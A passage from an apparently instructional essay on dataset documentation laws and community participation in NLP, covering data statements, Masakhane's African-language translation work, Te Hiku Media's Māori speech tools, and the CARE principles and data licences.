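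California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed any, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work. Developers must also describe the types of labels in the data and any cleaning they did.

Both laws therefore require some information about where data came from, and California's also covers who owns it, but neither requires a developer to explain who defined the labels, what annotators earned or whether they could object. A company could comply with the California law by stating that its data had labels for "harmful" and "harmless" answers, without publishing the guideline for telling them apart.

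The European summary is partly meant to help people enforce rights they already have, such as copyright. A newspaper that finds its website on the list can consult a lawyer, but a speaker of African American English who learns that a company used a particular web corpus has no comparable right to have more pages in that dialect included. Neither law would apply to the housing association's sorter, because it ranks letters and doesn't generate content.

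### The objection that this is paperwork

A sceptic could still see documentation as a way to look responsible without changing anything. A company can disclose that it paid annotators badly without raising their pay. Filling in forms also takes time that the team could have spent talking to the people represented in the data.

Bender and Friedman concede that data statements don't solve the problem of bias. They compare data statements to accessible software in the workplace. Employers still have to choose to hire disabled people, but they can't do so if the job depends on software that disabled people can't use. Similarly, the hospital in Abuja might ignore a data statement, but it had little chance of spotting the problem in advance without one.

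Gebru and colleagues also argue that writing the document should change the dataset. A team that must explain how people can withdraw their data may realise that it has provided no way to do so. This depends on the team writing the document while it can still change the dataset. Reid and Williams suspect that much documentation of speech data is written afterwards, if at all, when it is too late to undo the choices it describes.

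For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues didn't want anyone to automate datasheets. Arda and colleagues have now built a system that comes close to this, using a language model to draft Croissant files from papers for people to check. They argue that people can't document datasets by hand fast enough when developers add more than 32,000 a month to Hugging Face. The system does worst on the long answers about responsible use. It also can't supply information missing from a paper, so even the best draft will leave the funder field empty if the paper doesn't name one. Automation seems sensible for file sizes and licences, which involve little reflection, and for old datasets whose makers have moved on.

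Bender and Friedman warned that requiring data statements could narrow the range of languages in NLP research, even though the rule would be meant to widen it. They imagined a future in which the main NLP association makes detailed data statements a condition of publication. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls sharply, because the association rejects papers without review if their statements are missing or inadequate. Other researchers avoid making new datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy.

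The NeurIPS requirement raises this question in practice. In surveys for the 2025 conference's datasets track, carried out after papers had been accepted, 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly in hosting their data or producing the Croissant file. The surveys probably missed anyone who gave up before submitting. To find out whether the rule excludes people, the organisers would have to compare where submissions came from before and after it was introduced. They could also offer help with the files, as the association does in Bender and Friedman's story.

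Documents can also matter to people who don't build NLP systems. McMillan-Major and Bender want statements that affected communities and their advocates can understand, partly so that they can hold someone responsible for harm. Suppose the software firm's data statement warns against using the sorter on text messages, and another landlord does so anyway. The warning won't speed up a tenant's repair, but if the tenant complains to an ombudsman, the landlord can't easily claim that nobody could have known about the problem.

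## Participation and community control of data

A tenant who reads the sorter's data statement can complain about the program, but by then other people have decided what "urgent" means. In their bias-aware methodology, Havens and colleagues therefore ask who has agency in a project and who could gain more of it, and they recommend participatory action research to answer these questions.

Participatory action research involves the people concerned throughout, instead of leaving researchers to choose the question, collect the answers and publish. Together they agree on a problem, gather evidence, try a change, look at the result and start again. At the housing association, tenants might say that the real problem is never knowing when anyone will come. They and the office workers could log a month of letters, try giving every tenant a date, and count how many still write again, perhaps without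 ever asking for a sorter.

Most participation in NLP is more limited. It comes in four degrees, which differ in what people can decide:

| Degree | Example | What participants decide |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Archive staff discussed the Edinburgh team's models in a workshop | What to tell the researchers |
| Contributing data | Volunteers record sentences for Mozilla's Common Voice | Whether to take part |
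| Sharing decisions | Members of Masakhane, an African research network, choose what to work on | The agenda and the languages |
| Owning the data | Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, looks after recordings for five tribes | Who may use the recordings, and for what |

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate et al., 2020) describes a scale that runs from crowdsourcing, where participants only collect data, to "extreme citizen science", where they also help define the problem and interpret the results. The scale doesn't cover ownership, and someone can take part in every stage of a study and still have no say over who uses the data afterwards.

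### Masakhane and translation for African languages

The Masakhane network began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning meeting. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five major NLP conferences were African. The network's first paper, *Masakhane* (2020), lists its authors in random order after a symbol that stands for the whole community.

Anyone could join Masakhane, with no qualifications required. Members met online every week and voted on the agenda, and beginners followed tutorials to train a translation model using free computing resources. Each of the 33 people who contributed models chose the languages they cared about. Within a year, Masakhane had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries and had published 46 benchmarks, which are models with test scores for others to improve on. Most of these models translate from English into one of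 39 African languages.

Members had less choice about the training text. They trained most of the models on JW300, a collection of translations that a religious organisation had produced for missionary work. Some members set out to create their own text. A Nigerian team began translating its members' theses and personal religious stories into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian participant met Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

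Eleven members then volunteered to check translations, often with help from family or friends. In ten days, they corrected 707 sentences in nine languages, including the questions from a COVID-19 survey. The table shows six of the languages. BLEU measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, from 0 to 100. The last column is roughly the number of corrections per word, so lower is better.

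| Language | Training examples | BLEU on religious text | BLEU on the COVID survey | Corrections per word, COVID survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | 1.11 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | 0.92 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 0.09 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 0.53 |

The Dendi translations needed more corrections than they had words, which no one could have predicted from the score on religious text. The real drop in quality is probably larger than the table shows, because the volunteers started from the machine's wording, which tends to raise the overlap between its output and their corrected translations.

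Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data and similar scores on religious text, but very different results on the survey. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to Igbo's many dialects, which the model mixed, while the person correcting it had to choose one. This is plausible, but only Hausa had two separate evaluators, and they agreed only modestly. The Yoruba model also needed 0.51 corrections per word on a set of TED talks but only 0.09 on the survey, so the survey result may partly reflect a lenient evaluator.

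For many of its languages, the project described by Nekoto and colleagues produced the first human evaluation of a machine translation system. This is good evidence that participation made the evaluation possible, because outside teams usually had no speakers to ask. It doesn't show whether participation improved the translations, because nobody compared the models with those of a conventional team. Nekoto and colleagues judged the project mainly by its participants, languages and publications.

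By 2026, Masakhane was also funding projects through LINGUA Africa, a grant programme that the Masakhane African Languages Hub runs with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. According to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026), the programme offered up to $250,000 per project, and the Hub chose 26 winners from more than 800 applications. The grants can pay for work that volunteers used to do for nothing. But teams that want a grant have to persuade the Hub, whereas a member who wanted to work on Fon in 2020 needed nobody's approval.

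### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media started as a radio station in the far north of New Zealand in 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) traces the station's technical work to a meeting with elders and other native speakers in May 2013. Two resolutions passed at the meeting led the station into digital work, and the elders confirmed that its purpose is to pass on the Māori of their own region.

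The radio station Te Hiku Media had thousands of hours of recordings, but transcribing them by hand was slow, so in 2018 it set out to build a speech recogniser. Staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. They then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and provided over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. In 2019, the New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for Papa Reo, a platform for building language tools (announcement listed in Scoop's *Te Hiku Media*). Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as a seven-year project meant to let smaller Indigenous communities make their own tools and keep control of their data.

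Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), all at Te Hiku, describe this control in practice in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions of the recogniser handled this pronunciation. A new version made fewer errors overall but began to write "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

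The new version also confused "ko" and "kua", two words that can begin a sentence. Te Hiku's language specialists were willing to release it with this fault because either word was grammatical, but they would not accept the "wh" fault because the program would have failed on its owners' speech. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the problem. They added about 90 hours of Māori recordings with a lot of regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the fault and further reduced the overall error rate.

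The engineers added both kinds of recording, so it is unclear which one helped. But the specialists' authority clearly changed the product. If Te Hiku had only consulted them, the engineers could have ignored their comments and released the version with the better score.

On Te Hiku's own test set, Te Hiku measured a fall in the recogniser's word error rate from 27% to 10% over several versions. This improvement can't be attributed to community control alone, since the training data also grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the engineers switched to a newer kind of model. By 2026, the system's accuracy was 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Māori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University. Te Hiku has also proposed using its transcription tools in climate change research, in a project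 listed on the New Zealand government page *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* (MBIE).

### The CARE principles and community licences

Advocates of open science usually want data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These aims are silent on who benefits from the reuse. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles to address this:

- **Collective benefit** means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
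- **Authority to control** means that they should govern how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility** means that those who work with the data should be able to show how they support the people it came from.
- **Ethics** means that those people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

The principles have no legal force, so a community that wants to enforce them needs something like a contract. Te Hiku wrote a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence makes Te Hiku the caretaker of the data, not its owner, and requires that any benefit go to the people the data came from. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that users of the Papa Reo software interface must sign a legally binding agreement that forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and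 using the tools to build collections of Māori text or speech.

Other communities use labels to state their conditions for access and use. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in north-eastern North America, have attached Traditional Knowledge labels to recordings from 1890 held in the Library of Congress. Kukutai notes that nobody can enforce these conditions in court.

A contract is stronger than a label but binds only the people who sign it, so it doesn't bind a company that simply copies Māori broadcasts from the web. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent standard Māori, which they learned from text and audio that companies took without permission, according to Telkom University. The licence also makes Te Hiku a gatekeeper, because even a Māori start-up would have to accept its terms.

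The Masakhane Hub has taken the opposite approach. For a round of grants in January 2026, it required winners to release their datasets and models under open licences such as CC-BY, according to fundsforNGOs. CC-BY lets anyone, including a large company, use the work for profit if they give credit. Te Hiku objects that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so outsiders gain more from it.

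Both positions make sense for the people who hold them. Te Hiku has its own engineers and a large grant, so it can build tools without giving its recordings away. Africa has over 2,000 languages, and most of their speakers have no such organisation. If these speakers restrict access to the little data they have, there may be nobody to use it.

An individual and a community can also have competing claims to the same data. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings of one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell it from her real voice, they were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Under ordinary intellectual property rules, the voice belongs to Katipa, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective.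 He has not released it publicly and is discussing guardianship with her three tribes. Google helped fund the work without asking for a share, and Keegan used the money to pay Katipa.

### What stops practitioners

Communities seldom have this much control when someone else starts the project. Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, surveyed 47 people in the United States who work with language data, then held a focus group with five of them. Twenty-eight of the 47 said they considered involving people from diverse communities in making datasets, but only 18 described when or how. One explained that by the time they start work, "data is usually already collected".

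More than four in five respondents thought it at least fairly feasible to involve outside communities in annotation. The main obstacles they expected community members to face were getting access to the data and the time needed to become productive, each chosen by 45%. Only 23% chose label quality, which suggests that most didn't doubt that community members could do the work.

The focus group blamed employers more. One participant said companies look for the most data at the least cost before they think about diversity. A language engineer who had worked as an annotator for about two years said speed had mattered much more than quality. She also said finding a bias can be expensive and embarrassing for a company, which is a reason not to look for one.

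These answers probably overstate the field's interest in participation, because Cunningham and colleagues recruited partly through networks concerned with fairness in AI and chose the focus group's members for their interest in the topic. Industry interviews suggest similar barriers, though. For *Going Public* (2023), Groves and co-authors interviewed 12 practitioners and experts and were told that participation was expensive, that it depended on scattered individuals, and that companies had no incentive to be open about it. Some interviewees worried about exploiting the people they invited.

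### Unpaid work and decisions already made

Mona Sloane and co-authors generalise that worry in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They point out that machine learning already relies on huge amounts of participation, such as the labels people supply when they click on pictures of traffic lights to prove they are human. Most people get no pay or credit for this. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people in to make a project look legitimate. Abeba Birhane and co-authors, who discuss both Masakhane and Te Hiku in *Power to the People?* (2022), raise a similar concern that a company may be the main beneficiary if it involves people only to improve its model's performance.

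Masakhane's evaluators were unpaid, so the first criticism applies to them, but they also received training, credit and a choice of tasks. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, and more than ten participants later published their own papers. These are much better terms than most crowdworkers get, but they still favour people who can afford to work unpaid. Paying participants, as Keegan did, is the obvious remedy.

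It is harder to tell whether participation is a cover for decisions already made, but a useful test is whether it changed anything. The Edinburgh team added a label for omissions after talking to archivists, and Te Hiku held back a release. If the housing association invites tenants to a workshop after signing the contract for the sorter, the tenants can at most adjust the sorter. The association could instead meet them before it signs, then publish each suggestion and what became of it. An organisation could still do this for show, but tenants would at least see which of their suggestions it had ignored.

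### Who speaks for a community

Participants may also differ from the people they represent. Masakhane works through online chat, video calls and a code-sharing site, so a Dendi speaker without a reliable internet connection cannot take part. Te Hiku is answerable to five tribes, but 84% of their members live outside the far north. A member in Auckland might care more about a speech recogniser that handles English than about how "wh" is pronounced in her grandparents' region.

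One answer is that representatives don't have to be typical if the people they represent can hold them to account. Te Hiku's trustees represent the five tribes, so members have someone to complain to. The eleven tenants whom the software firm consulted are in a weaker position, because the firm and the front desk picked them. An elected tenants' committee could replace a member who had grown too friendly with the managers. But tenants who have given up complaining are unlikely to vote, so the firm would still need to seek some of them out.

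### General-purpose models

The developers of a system that sorts tenants' letters can consult the tenants it affects, but a general-purpose model affects too many people to list. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh et al., 2024) examines this problem. Participation works best when people discuss a specific use in a specific place. Developers of a general-purpose model don't know most of its uses in advance, so they can ask the public only about broad principles. A tenant's agreement that a model should be "fair" doesn't tell them how it should handle a letter about mould.

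Suresh and co-authors propose a layer between the general model and each application, where people in one field develop shared data, rules and oversight. In housing, for example, landlords' and tenants' organisations could maintain a shared definition of "urgent" and a set of test letters, including apologetic ones. Any firm that used a general model to build a system for sorting tenants' letters would have to pass the test. Tenants would then need to get mould counted as urgent only once, instead of persuading each landlord separately.

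This seems more realistic than asking everybody about everything, but the general model's makers still decide what goes into it. Tenants could reject a model that failed their test, but couldn't make a developer collect different text. Te Hiku gives speakers more control by building a separate system, which costs millions of dollars and so far covers only a few tasks. Keegan hopes to go further and build language models that individual tribes own.

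### Refusing to collect or build

Participation means little unless people can refuse. Speakers can decline to give data, keep a finished system private or oppose a project altogether. Michael Running Wolf, who works on speech recognition for Native American languages, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. He said that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data or give them access to it, and that a tribe's authority ends at its borders.

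Refusal is the better outcome when people can't prevent later uses that would hurt them, as with recordings that might improve the monitoring of prisoners' calls. It also makes sense when a simpler remedy would do, or when the system works too poorly to use. Masakhane's Dendi model, for example, was worth building as a first attempt, but a health service that used it to send out advice on COVID-19 would have endangered people.

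It is hard to decide who may refuse because one person's data can reveal things about others. Katipa can refuse on her own behalf, and a tribe has a good claim to help decide how stories that belong to all its members are used. It has a weaker claim to stop a member from using her own voice as she likes. Outsiders should be the most hesitant to refuse on others' behalf. A foreign university that declines to build a translator because it might do harm makes the decision for the speakers and gives them no more say than a company that builds one without asking.

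Refusing to share language data can disadvantage the speakers themselves. The Masakhane Hub warned in January 2026 that more than a billion speakers of African languages risk exclusion from new technologies (Sierra Leone Telegraph, *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*, 2026). Te Hiku Media acknowledges that when communities withhold knowledge to protect it, they sometimes also keep it from their own people, and it is no longer passed down.

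Refusing to share data may not keep a language out of AI either. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig was still urging people not to give data to companies that "don't care about us". Chatbots had learned Māori years earlier. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, complained to Scoop (2024) that OpenAI's and Google's tools pronounced it badly. A child who hears Māori only from these tools may learn their pronunciation. This is a good reason for a community to build its own system, even if it would have preferred that companies had not built theirs.

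How much people lose by refusing depends on their alternatives. The tenants would lose very little without the letter sorter, because three office workers can read the day's letters in half an hour. Dendi speakers could also do without machine translation for a 39-question survey, which a person could translate in an afternoon. They would lose far more by refusing it for the textbooks, court forms and medical leaflets that nobody is likely to pay a person to translate.
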